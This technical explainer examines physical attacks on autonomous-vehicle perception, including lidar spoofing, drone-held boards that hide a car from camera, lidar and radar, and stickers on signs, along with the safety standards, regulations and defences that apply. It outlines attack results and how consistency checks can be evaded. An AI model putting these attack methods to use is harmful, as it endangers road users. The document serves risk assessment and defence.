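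- **Tracking** bridges short gaps in detection, so an attacker has to keep an object hidden for many frames. But a tracker also ignores brief detections to avoid false alarms. If an attack hides a car in nearly every frame, the tracker may discard the few frames in which the detector finds it.
- **Fusion** helps if the attack affects only one sensor, because the camera may still detect an object that has disappeared from the lidar data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had faced sensor fusion in their tests.
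- **Maps** can tell a car about a permanent stop sign that someone has covered with stickers. They can't tell it about a pedestrian.

These defences also work better against some attackers' goals than others. Zhang and colleagues say that current equipment makes it difficult to spoof an object close enough to cause immediate hard braking. They consider it more feasible to spoof a moving vehicle farther away, which the car's prediction software then expects to cut in. In this case, the tracker and the prediction software make the false object more convincing.

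### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar at 60 km/h

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested lidar spoofing on a private test road. Earlier attacks had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and from up to 15 m away. The team placed a laser beside the road and aimed it automatically at the lidar on an approaching car from up to 110 m away, trying to hide a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane.

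They tested two recent lidars. The second has *pulse fingerprinting*, which lets a lidar recognise its own laser pulses and reject others, so the team used a modified attack. At 60 km/h, the results were:

| Distance to the pedestrian | First lidar: detected without attack | First lidar: attack success | Second lidar: detected without attack | Second lidar: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
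| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |

The result for the first lidar is strong evidence that the attack works, because the detector nearly always found the pedestrian without it. The 50% success rate for the second lidar at 20 to 30 m is little evidence, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack.

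Sato and colleagues treat 20 m as the critical distance because a car travelling at 60 km/h can brake to a stop in that distance. That figure leaves out reaction time and assumes braking at about 7 m/s². With the example car's 6 m/s² and 0.7 seconds to react, stopping takes about 35 m. An attack that works down to 35 m is therefore enough to cause a collision, and the attack on the second lidar came close to that distance.

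The car at 60 km/h wasn't driving itself, so the team ran an end-to-end test on a small vehicle with an older lidar, running the open-source driving system Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when there was one. In another test, a spoofed wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

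The vehicle's detection software grouped nearby lidar points into objects without using a trained model. Replacing machine learning with simpler software therefore doesn't protect a car if the attack removes data both need. However, the vehicle detected objects with lidar alone, so the crash doesn't show what would happen to a car that also used cameras and radar.

Adding false objects required a lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, so it is harder with many newer lidars, which vary their timing. Mirrors may avoid this problem because they reflect the lidar's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add and remove objects and reports hazardous driving by Autoware, though its attack framework relied on a simulator.

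### Attacking several sensors at once

Fusion protects a car best when an attacker can reach only one sensor. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked camera, lidar and radar together in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. Two drones held small boards near a parked car while the researchers drove a test vehicle towards it, from 30 m away to 5 m. They counted the parked car as detected if any of the three sensors found it, the rule most favourable to the defender.

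| | Lidar | Camera | Radar | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with the car detected, no attack | 97% | 99% | 100% | About 100% |
| Share of frames with the car detected, under attack | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

These sensors would almost never all miss the car in the same frame by chance, but under attack they did so in 90% of frames. A monitor that compares them would therefore usually have found no disagreement. The result hardly changed between 5 and 20 mph, or when the researchers disguised the boards as advertising on the parked car.

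The remaining detections came too late. At 20 mph (32 km/h), the example car would need about 13 m to react and stop, but the sensors never detected the parked car beyond 15 m and detected it in only 5% of frames between 15 and 10 m. When the researchers fed these results into Apollo's planner, the simulated vehicle hit the parked car in both scenes, whereas without the attack it had stopped 8 m short.

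These results depended on full knowledge of the perception system and on a location the researchers had chosen and modelled in advance. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker could get that knowledge from open-source software or by buying the same car and reverse-engineering it. That is plausible for Apollo, but it would be harder to do for a commercial robotaxi that nobody outside the company can buy.

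An attacker may not need to reach every sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked only the camera images of five camera-lidar fusion models, using recorded driving data, and reduced their mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. The way a system combines its sensors seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor influences the final confidence. In a design that merges finished detections, the shares were 37% for lidar, 35% for camera and 28% for radar, while in one camera-radar network the radar's share was 99%. An assessor should ask for an estimate of each sensor's influence before accepting a second sensor as protection.

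The newest multi-sensor result comes from a less realistic test. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), Khan added matching false objects to the camera images and lidar points of 400 recorded scenes, and the perception model accepted them in 85.5% of cases. This shows that agreement between two sensors doesn't prove an object is real, but not that anyone could produce both signals, correctly aligned, in front of a moving car.

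The main experiments each lack something that a real attack would need:

| Experiment | Closest to real conditions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on signs | Unmodified production cars | 5 mph; the result was a missing symbol on a display |
| Lidar spoofing | A real car at 60 km/h | The self-driving crash happened at 5 km/h with lidar alone |
| Boards against three sensors | A real car with all three sensors | Full knowledge of the system; the collision was simulated |

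### Whether anyone has done this on public roads

These experiments took place on private roads, in a car park, in simulators or on recorded data. They show what researchers can do, but none is a confirmed case of someone maliciously manipulating a car's perception in public traffic. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but whether an attack caused any of them can't be determined from that total.

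A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful one can look like an ordinary perception error. The laser in the lidar experiment is invisible to people, and a drone can leave within seconds. An investigator reading the vehicle's log might find only that the model failed to detect a pedestrian. If investigators recognised one attack in ten, there would be a 5% chance of no confirmed cases after 28 attacks.

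Even so, attacks are probably uncommon, because frequent attacks in one place would produce clusters of similar failures, which a fleet operator would probably notice. Most people who want to damage a car also have easier ways to do it, such as throwing a rock. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers might instead spoof lidar to damage the reputation of automated driving. They describe their equipment as costly but see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads, though they acknowledge that they may not know about all the countermeasures companies have.

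The past frequency of attacks is also a poor guide to future risk. Unlike fog, attacks can become more common after a researcher publishes a paper about them, when the equipment gets cheaper, or when someone gains a reason to use it.

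## Rating manipulation in the safety and security analyses

Car manufacturers have to plan for people altering stop signs to cause crashes, even though doing so may be a crime. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess and treat vehicle cybersecurity risks before they can get type approval. It is less clear which team inside the company is responsible for attacks on signs. The safety standards leave attacks to the cybersecurity standard, but cybersecurity engineers mostly protect networks, software and hardware, and someone who puts stickers on a sign doesn't tamper with any of these.

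### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 is the easiest standard to rule out because it covers only hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). When stickers make a model miss a stop sign, the camera, chip and program all work as built. The 2018 edition added references to cybersecurity, but it still covers only hazards caused by malfunctions.

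It is less clear whether ISO 21448 covers sticker attacks. ISO excludes "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" from the standard. The second exclusion fits a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a hands-on sensor better than a stranger with stickers, who isn't using the system. However, ISO's list of hazard causes places passive infrastructure and foreseeable misuse by other road users under ISO 21448, and assigns only an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434.

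Whether the standards cover a sticker attack depends on the definition of a security vulnerability. UNECE defines it as a weakness of an asset or mitigation that a threat can exploit, which would include a model's sensitivity to stickers. If the term means only a way into the vehicle, such as an open port or a stolen key, neither the safety nor the security standards cover the attack.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors in AI models but not deliberate attacks on them. According to ISO, it addresses risks from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. Deliberate manipulation does not appear in its scope clause, and neither security nor attacks appear in its clause headings. A trade guide, Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, nevertheless claims that the document addresses cybersecurity. Pavlitska and colleagues make the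 narrower claim that it deals with a model's lack of robustness, which attackers can exploit. Developers could therefore use it to make a model harder to fool, but they would need another method to rate the attack.

ISO describes the last of the four, ISO/SAE 21434, as setting "engineering requirements for cybersecurity risk management" for vehicle electronics, including components and interfaces, from concept to decommissioning. ISO/SAE (2021) adds that the standard should help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods". It is the best fit of the four because a camera and its detection model are vehicle components, although the scope clause doesn't mention changes to the scene.

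### Nothing broken and nothing breached

The car's usual checks would all pass as it approached the altered sign:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensor health | The camera delivers intact images on time |
| Hardware diagnostics | Both processor cores compute the same answer |
| Software integrity | The model file is the one the manufacturer installed |
| Network monitoring | No unknown device sends messages |

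If stickers alter a road sign, a functional safety engineer would find no fault in the system, and a cybersecurity engineer would find no intrusion. A SOTIF engineer would see the model's weakness but could reasonably classify the stickers as an attack. Each could pass the case to another team, so the manufacturer needs to assign it an owner in writing. An assessor can ask for the owner's name and the analysis that covers the altered sign.

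### A threat analysis for the altered sign

Cybersecurity engineers rate such cases with a *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). The clause headings of ISO/SAE 21434, as reproduced by the electronics site eefocus, list its steps in order: assets, threat scenarios, impact, attack paths, feasibility, risk value and risk treatment. Suppose a Level 4 car drives through a town at 50 km/h and detects stop signs only with its camera.

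The *asset* is what needs protecting. For camera perception, Pavlitska and colleagues consider the sensor data, the model's behaviour and its outputs to be assets. Here the asset is the integrity of the output, meaning that the object list contains a stop sign whenever there is one on the road.

The *damage scenario* is the harm that could follow if the asset loses this property. Here, the car drives into a junction without stopping, a crossing vehicle hits it, and someone dies. In the *threat scenario* that leads to this harm, someone puts stickers on the sign and the model fails to detect it. The impact gets the highest rating because people could die.

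An *attack path* is a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", according to a personal transcription of the standard by a blogger, Vicky. Engineers commonly rate its feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment that the attacker needs. The ratings below are illustrative:

| Attack path | What the attacker needs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Design stickers for an unknown model | Machine-learning expertise, a similar model and tests on the target car | Low |
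| Copy a pattern that someone has published for this car | A printer and a few minutes at the sign | High |
| Cover the sign with a bag | A bag | High |

The low rating in the first row is consistent with the tests on production cars, in which published stickers failed in 28 of 30 cases. But if someone publishes a pattern that works on this car, attackers can immediately use the second path, even though the car has not changed. The analysis therefore needs updating for as long as the cars are on the road.

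The third path is the easiest, and an analysis limited to clever attacks on neural networks will miss it. It also fools human drivers, so automation didn't introduce the risk. The stickers do pose a new risk, because a human driver would still stop.

High impact and high feasibility give a high risk, which the team can avoid, reduce, share or accept. The manufacturer could avoid it by excluding roads where the car would rely only on the camera to know where to stop. The team could reduce it by training the model on altered signs, which may help against stickers but not against a bag over the sign. A map of permanent stop signs could help against all three attack paths.

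Pavlitska and colleagues rated a similar case, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road. They rated its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and its risk as high. As countermeasures, they proposed adversarial training (training on manipulated images) and better physical robustness. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or an expert panel. Some ratings are debatable. For instance, they call it easy to slip manipulated images into the training data, but an attacker would have to get the images past the manufacturer's data collection and checks.

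### Exposure and feasibility measure different things

In a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, an engineer would rate the event "the car doesn't stop at a stop sign". People could die (S3), the car meets stop signs on most trips (E4), and nobody on board can intervene (C3), which gives ASIL D. If crossing drivers can usually brake in time, C2 is defensible and the result is ASIL C.

Severity and controllability carry over to the threat analysis, because a crash is just as bad whatever caused it. Exposure doesn't carry over:

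| | Exposure | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often the car is in the driving situation | How much effort the attack takes |
| Evidence | Maps and driving records | Attack tests, equipment prices and access to the target |
| When it changes | The car gets new routes or the roads change | Someone publishes a method or the equipment gets cheaper |

Confusing the two can remove the attack from the analysis. If an engineer treats "approaching an altered stop sign" as the driving situation, she might rate exposure E1 because altered signs are rare. The sum then falls from 10 to 7, which is ASIL A. With E0, the event would get no ASIL. But a sign can be easy to alter even if nobody has done it yet.

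Exposure is also an average over ordinary driving, whereas an attacker chooses the place and time. Suppose a crossing vehicle is close enough for a collision in 1 of every 50 passes on average, but in half of passes at the busiest junction. A model that misses 1 sign in 1,000 at random would cause a collision about once in 50,000 passes. If an attacker alters the sign at the busiest junction so that the model misses it 90% of the time, 45% of passes there would end in a collision.

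### Why failure rates don't carry over

A formula generalises the earlier example of two detectors. If each channel misses an object with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its misses has a cause that also affects the other channel, both miss the same object with probability

*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 1 in 1,000 and an assumed *β* of 5%, the shared causes contribute 50 joint misses per million objects and coincidence contributes about one.

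| Relationship between the channels | Both miss the object |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in a million |
| 5% of misses have a shared cause | About 5 in 100,000 |
| One attack defeats both and works 90% of the time | 9 in 10 during the attack |

During an attack, the channels' ordinary miss rates no longer matter. Halving both rates would reduce joint misses that happen by chance to a quarter and joint misses with a shared cause to a half, but it would not change the last row.

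ISO allows the root cause of a common cause failure to be "internal or external" to the elements that fail, so an attack that fools both channels seems to qualify. But raising *β* to include attacks would hide the risk to the pedestrian an attacker chooses, whom the car will almost certainly fail to detect. If someone attacked one encounter in a million, successful attacks would add 0.9 joint misses per million encounters, less than 2% of the 51 that occur anyway. Attacks would have to affect about one encounter in 18,000 to match the ordinary joint misses. Nobody can measure the attack rate in advance either, because it depends on what people decide to do.

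Showing that two channels make unrelated errors in ordinary driving doesn't solve this. In the experiment with drones and boards, the three sensors' separate miss rates during the attack would give a joint miss rate of 89% if the misses were independent, and the measured rate was 90%. Redundancy failed because the attack raised all three miss rates at once, which didn't require the sensors' errors to be correlated.

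Comparing the channels may not expose the attack either, because they can all output the same empty road. ISO uses the term *common mode failure* for several elements failing in the same way from one cause.

Errors caused by attacks also repeat in a way that chance errors usually don't. If 200 cars of one fleet pass a junction each day and each misses the sign once in 1,000 passes, the fleet misses it on average once every five days. If someone alters the sign so that cars miss it 90% of the time, the fleet misses it about 180 times a day until someone notices.

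A developer can still use ASIL decomposition, but the independence that justifies it covers failures and ordinary shared causes, not attacks. The safety case should state this limit and separately address attacks that defeat both channels.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Regulation No. 155 covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The United States does not apply it. In countries that do, the manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protection.

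The approval authority must refuse approval if the assessment is missing or leaves out a threat listed in Annex 5. It also tests sample vehicles, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high. If a manufacturer rates the altered sign as a low risk, the authority is therefore less likely to test for it.

Annex 5 lists threats and the mitigations that belong to them. Several entries come close to the altered sign, but most of their mitigations don't help:

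| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | Use against stickers on a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker needs no remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access | None, because the sign is on a public road |
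| Spoofed messages, such as satellite-positioning messages | Checking that messages are authentic and intact | None, because a stop sign carries no digital signature |
| Falsified driving data, such as speed or mileage | Access control, and comparing data from different sources | Comparing the camera's output with a map could help |

These gaps don't excuse the manufacturer. UNECE requires it to assess "any other relevant risk" and to use a different mitigation where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. Researchers have published attacks on sign recognition for years, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the risk is irrelevant to a car that reads signs. It might instead argue, weakly, that the regulation concerns "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and that a road sign isn't such a component. The attack works through the camera and the computer, which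 are electronic components.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records a UN workshop's conclusions that the regulation had its main impact through threat analysis and that its Annex 5 shouldn't become a checklist.

After the sale, the manufacturer must continue to monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities until no vehicle of the type is still in operation, report at least once a year, and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". A car sold in 2026 may still be on the road in 2040 with a perception model whose weaknesses are by then well known. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis these duties have after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer has ceased operations.

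The vehicle must also provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks. If the attack were an altered sign, a log of network traffic would show nothing unusual, so investigators would need the camera images.

Work on amending the regulation has focused on other problems. By May 2026 the responsible UN group was discussing vehicles built in several stages and separate approval for components. The UK had also proposed rules for companies that operate automated vehicles, because an attacker who breaks into an operator's systems might send unauthorised requests to its cars. The published summaries of these proposals don't mention altered signs or other changes to the scene.

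### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 addresses this kind of attack more explicitly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protective measures must cover inputs designed to make a model err, which would include the stickers.

Pavlitska and colleagues oversimplify when they present the Act as requiring robustness in high-risk uses such as automated driving, because its robustness requirement, Article 15, doesn't directly bind makers of type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) excludes products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from most of the Act. Article 109 instead amends the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), on the general safety of vehicles. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules for automated vehicles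 under that regulation, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.

The rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, are of this kind, so a future revision could turn Article 15 into concrete duties or tests. Until then, Regulation No. 155 remains the more direct obligation. This is the position under the Act as adopted in 2024. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a manufacturer should confirm that the amended text still excludes type-approved vehicles before relying on the exclusion.

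### One joint analysis or two

Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint workflow in which the team defines the item once, identifies hazards and threats together, rates each with its own method, and compares the resulting safety and security goals. They argue mainly that the same weakness often causes both kinds of problem, such as missing a dirty sign and missing an altered one. If the analyses are separate, two teams might each rate their half of the problem as tolerable, or develop two remedies when one would be enough.

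A joint analysis can also expose conflicts between remedies. A security team might want the car to stop whenever it suspects manipulation, while the safety team has a goal that forbids hard braking without cause. The regulation also supports joint analysis, because UNECE wants approval authorities to have staff who know automotive risk assessment and gives ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as examples.

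The case for separate analyses is that the ratings need different evidence and become outdated at different speeds. An exposure rating may hold for years, but a new paper can change a feasibility rating in a day. Companies also have good reason to restrict access to detailed attack paths, while many engineers and suppliers need to read the hazard analysis. A combined score would also make it easier to mistakenly lower an attack's rating because attacks are rare.

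The joint workflow avoids that mistake because it keeps the two scales apart, but it is still a proposal. Its developers applied it only to camera perception, using their own ratings. They didn't compare it with separate analyses, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more problems than separate analyses do.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for both teams to use the same item definition, list of harmful outcomes and list of the model's known weaknesses. The safety team would then rate the hazards, the security team would rate the attacks, and both would have to approve each remedy. For the altered sign, the SOTIF engineers would handle the model's weakness, the cybersecurity engineers would handle the attack paths and their ratings, and one named person would be responsible for ensuring that the car responds adequately.

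## Designing fallbacks that an attacker can trigger or disable

The response to an altered sign is hard to design even when one person is responsible for it. Designers of ordinary fallbacks assume that a dangerous failure leaves a trace, that false alarms happen by accident, and that the backup's sensors still work. An attacker can make each assumption false.

### When no monitor notices the attack

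A fallback starts only after an alarm, so designers assume that a dangerous failure will disturb something a monitor checks, for example by delaying an image, lowering a confidence score, or making a tracked pedestrian disappear. An attacker who knows the checks can look for an attack that disturbs none of them.

Such an attacker might aim for a confident misclassification, like a pedestrian labelled as a statue, which the formal monitor FAME missed. Bad weather and partly hidden pedestrians produced only two of these errors in 100 difficult runs, but an attacker can search for them. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it stores the true class of every object, but a car on the road doesn't have that information.

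Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes simulations in which the vehicle ahead was removed from a car's object list. When that vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when perception was intact. The emergency brake treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and acted 0.6 seconds late on average, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 15 m. The researchers edited the object list instead of attacking a sensor, so the result shows what a successful attack could cause, but not how easy such an attack would be.

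### When the attacker wants the car to stop

An attacker can choose when and where a false alarm occurs, but designers usually treat false alarms as random events spread over many roads. In the same simulations, a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In 38.7% of those runs, the time gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 seconds, which made a rear-end collision more likely.

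An attacker may not need to fool perception. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searches the planning software of Apollo and Autoware for situations in which harmless objects make a car needlessly cautious. Of the nine weaknesses it reports, seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

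One weakness came from a safety margin in Apollo 5.0. The software kept the car 0.4 m away from stationary objects and treated the lane as blocked if less than the car's width of 2.11 m remained. If someone put two cardboard boxes opposite each other, just outside a lane 2.8 m wide, the software would calculate 2.0 m of free space and stop, although the car would fit with about 34 cm to spare on each side. The detector would have located both boxes correctly, so making it more robust wouldn't prevent the stop.

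Wan and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose to stop a vehicle on a motorway ramp or in front of a fire station. The one-way rule in ISO 23793-1 can make this worse, because a few seconds of manipulation could leave the vehicle blocking a lane until a human helps.

### When the attack reaches the backup's sensors too

A modest backup is normally defensible because it is unlikely to fail by chance during the one minute it is needed. This reasoning doesn't apply when an attacker chooses when the backup is needed and keeps attacking while the car tries to stop.

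In the earlier experiment, drones and boards hid a parked car from camera, lidar and radar at the same time. An attacker can also make false objects appear in more than one sensor. In Khan's digital simulation, the perception model accepted 88% of false cars and 83% of false pedestrians when the camera and lidar data matched. The objects were 20 to 40 m ahead, within the example car's braking distance. After an unexplained alarm, that car brakes at once if its lidar finds an obstacle that close, so a matching false object would make the lidar check trigger hard braking.

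The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a 3D-printed object that misled real cameras and lidars. It also covers an attack that changes only the lidar data but keeps them consistent with the camera image, so the attack gets past some defences against lidar spoofing.

A degraded mode can make an attack easier. If an attacker blinds the cameras first, the car relies on lidar and radar, which leaves fewer sensors to fool.

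### Checking sensors and frames against each other

Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that consistency checks work because most attacks are imprecise or fail in some frames. For example, researchers found it much harder to mislead a car's trajectory prediction for six frames than for one. Physical rules can also expose a false object. A real vehicle blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it, so a cluster of points is suspicious if the lidar still detects the road behind it.

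*AD²* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares cameras with overlapping views, as well as successive frames. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor that needs only one camera. It compares the detector's boxes with the output of a segmentation model, which outlines each object in the same image. If the segmentation model outlines a person where the detector has no box, the monitor raises an alarm. But both models process the same altered pixels, so an attacker who knows both can try to fool them together.

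Reported results for temporal checks can overstate how well they detect attacks. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) studies vehicles that share perception data and measures how similar the object list is from one frame to the next, dividing the number of objects in both frames by the number in either. This score was about 0.8 in normal driving and often below 0.3 under attack, but those attacks digitally disrupted much of the object list. If a patch hides one pedestrian among ten objects, the score is 0.9 in the frame where the pedestrian disappears, and later frames look normal.

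An attacker who knows about the check can also design an attack that avoids triggering it. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of camera drones that follow a target, such an attack triggered a consistency check only 2.8% of the time, less than the check's reported false-alarm rate of 5%.

A stored map can make up for a hidden permanent sign only if the map is up to date and the car knows its own position, and an attacker may be able to shift the car's position estimate. Few measurements of how well map checks resist attacks appear to have been published, so a developer would have to make its own.

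### Filters, adversarial training and random detectors

*Input filtering* tries to find and remove a patch before the detector processes the image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such defences and two certified ones on photographs of pedestrians. Their 94 patches cut the average precision of 11 detectors to 31%. The table shows four of the filters:

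| Filter | Average precision under attack | Time per image | If the attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet, which looks for regions unlike ordinary images | 77% | 71 ms | More vulnerable than PAD |
| PAD, which uses a large segmentation model | 76% | About 30 s | Largely unaffected |
| LGS, which smooths areas of strong contrast | 72% | Too slow for most frames | Smooth patches get past it |
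| SAC, which outlines the patch and removes it | 61% | 44 ms | Easily bypassed |

PAD resisted informed attackers best, but the example car would travel 750 m while PAD processed one image. In tests on photographs of printed patches, PAD also misclassified people as patches and removed them, so it did worse than many other filters. An assessor should therefore ask for measurements of speed, ordinary accuracy and resistance to an informed attacker, all taken on the same version of a defence.

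Adversarial training on manipulated images doesn't slow the model down, but the model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on their larger collection of patches and tested them on a patch design that wasn't in it. Average precision rose from 4% to 71% with one defence, SAC, but only from 18% to 22% with another, Adyolo.

Another approach is to make the detector unpredictable. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different detectors for each frame. They assume that an attacker may know the whole design except those numbers. They train the system only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on examples of known attacks. They report that it outperformed five other defences and let a simulated car stop at a stop sign with patches on it.

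Running ten detectors cut processing speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. At that rate, waiting for three alarms in a row takes 0.56 seconds, but the example car has only 0.5 seconds on a wet road before its backup must start taking over. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a faster mode, which runs one detector and adds the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. A sign that this detector has never found won't trigger the others, because it was never tracked.

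Accepting an object that only one of the ten detectors finds would also cause more false alarms. Wu and colleagues use the disagreement between detectors to tell hidden objects from false ones. Their defence covers attacks that hide or distort real objects, but not attacks that create false ones.

### What a certificate against patches guarantees

A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a defined kind can change the result. One such defence, PatchCleanser, masks parts of the image and checks whether the result changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a network that classifies German road signs.

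PatchCleanser uses 36 overlapping masks, placed so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size. It certifies an image if the network gives the right answer with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch to that image, the network still gives the right answer with the mask that covers the patch, whichever second mask is added. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong answer, but adding the covering mask restores the right one. PatchCleanser accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same with every second mask, so the patch can't make it output a wrong answer.

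The proof requires the network to recognise a sign with large parts hidden. With ordinary training it usually couldn't, because one mask can cover the digits that separate a limit of 30 from one of 80. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the network on masked images:

| Share of signs classified correctly | Ordinary training | Training on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
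| No patch, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patch, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any permitted patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |

When no patch is present, the specially trained network with the defence makes nearly eight times as many errors as the ordinary network (6.3% against 0.8%). The researchers designed their patches to fool the network without its defence, so the 85.7% doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. The 60.0% holds for any attacker who stays within the limits, including an informed one.

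The certificate covers only one square patch on 2.4% of the image, which is a sticker about 9 cm across if a sign 60 cm wide fills the image. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, two stickers far apart or a bag over the sign. The network classifies signs that another component has found, so the certificate gives no protection if the patch keeps that component from finding the sign. The team trained each network once, tested 2,000 images and used only digital patches.

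Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, against a single patch on pedestrian images. Average precision was 69% with ObjectSeeker, 87% with NutNet and 32% without a defence. NutNet scored higher, but it offers no guarantee against other attacks.

A certificate also can't directly trigger a fallback. Saxena and colleagues certify an image they know is clean and whose correct label they know, but a moving car has neither a guaranteed clean image nor the correct label. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images that may already contain a patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies defences that guarantee a warning instead of a correct answer. A warning is more useful for triggering a fallback, but it brings back the problem of false alarms.

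### When to stop if an attacker can raise alarms

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 100, in any unit. If the probability of a hazard is *p*, driving on costs 100*p* on average and stopping costs 1 − *p*. Stopping is cheaper when

*p* > 1/101,

or about 1%. If 2% of alarms are real, the car should therefore stop at every alarm, although 98% of the stops are needless.

Under this rule, an attacker can stop the car whenever she likes by imitating whatever it treats as a 2% risk. If she does this often, she also lowers the proportion of alarms that are real. Suppose a fleet normally has 1,000 alarms, 20 of them real, and she adds 9,000 false ones. Only 0.2% are now real, so an operator who applies the same rule with updated figures will ignore them all, which disables the fallback for the 20 real hazards too.

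A milder response limits the damage. Assume that slowing down costs 0.1 when it is needless and cuts the cost of a real hazard from 100 to 40, because the car can stop in a shorter distance. The total costs are then:

| Response to every alarm | 1,000 alarms, 20 real | 10,000 alarms, 20 real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Slow down | 898 | 1,798 |
| Stop | 980 | 9,980 |

With these costs, the car should slow down when the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.2% and stop when it exceeds about 2.2%. The exact thresholds depend on the invented costs, but in general a mild first response, such as slowing down, gives an attacker less to gain from each false alarm and the operator less reason to switch it off.

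The harm from stopping also depends on the place. If a needless stop just past a blind bend does 50 units of harm instead of 1, driving on has a lower expected harm than stopping until the probability of a hazard reaches 33%. A single threshold for every road therefore helps an attacker, who will choose the places where stopping is most dangerous.

### Comparing the responses

Ganiuly and colleagues tested a *graded slowdown*, in which a simulated car drove more cautiously when its detections became unstable. In the highway runs where the vehicle ahead disappeared, this cut the crash rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and made trips 6.8% longer. When detections flickered on and off, limiting how abruptly the braking could change eliminated repeated braking and accelerating in 78.5% of the affected runs.

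The researchers also required an obstacle to appear in three successive frames before the car braked hard, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Nearly three quarters of the false obstacles that had triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which probably explains much of the improvement. An attacker can make a false obstacle last longer, but the researchers set the durations in advance and didn't test an attacker who knew the rule.

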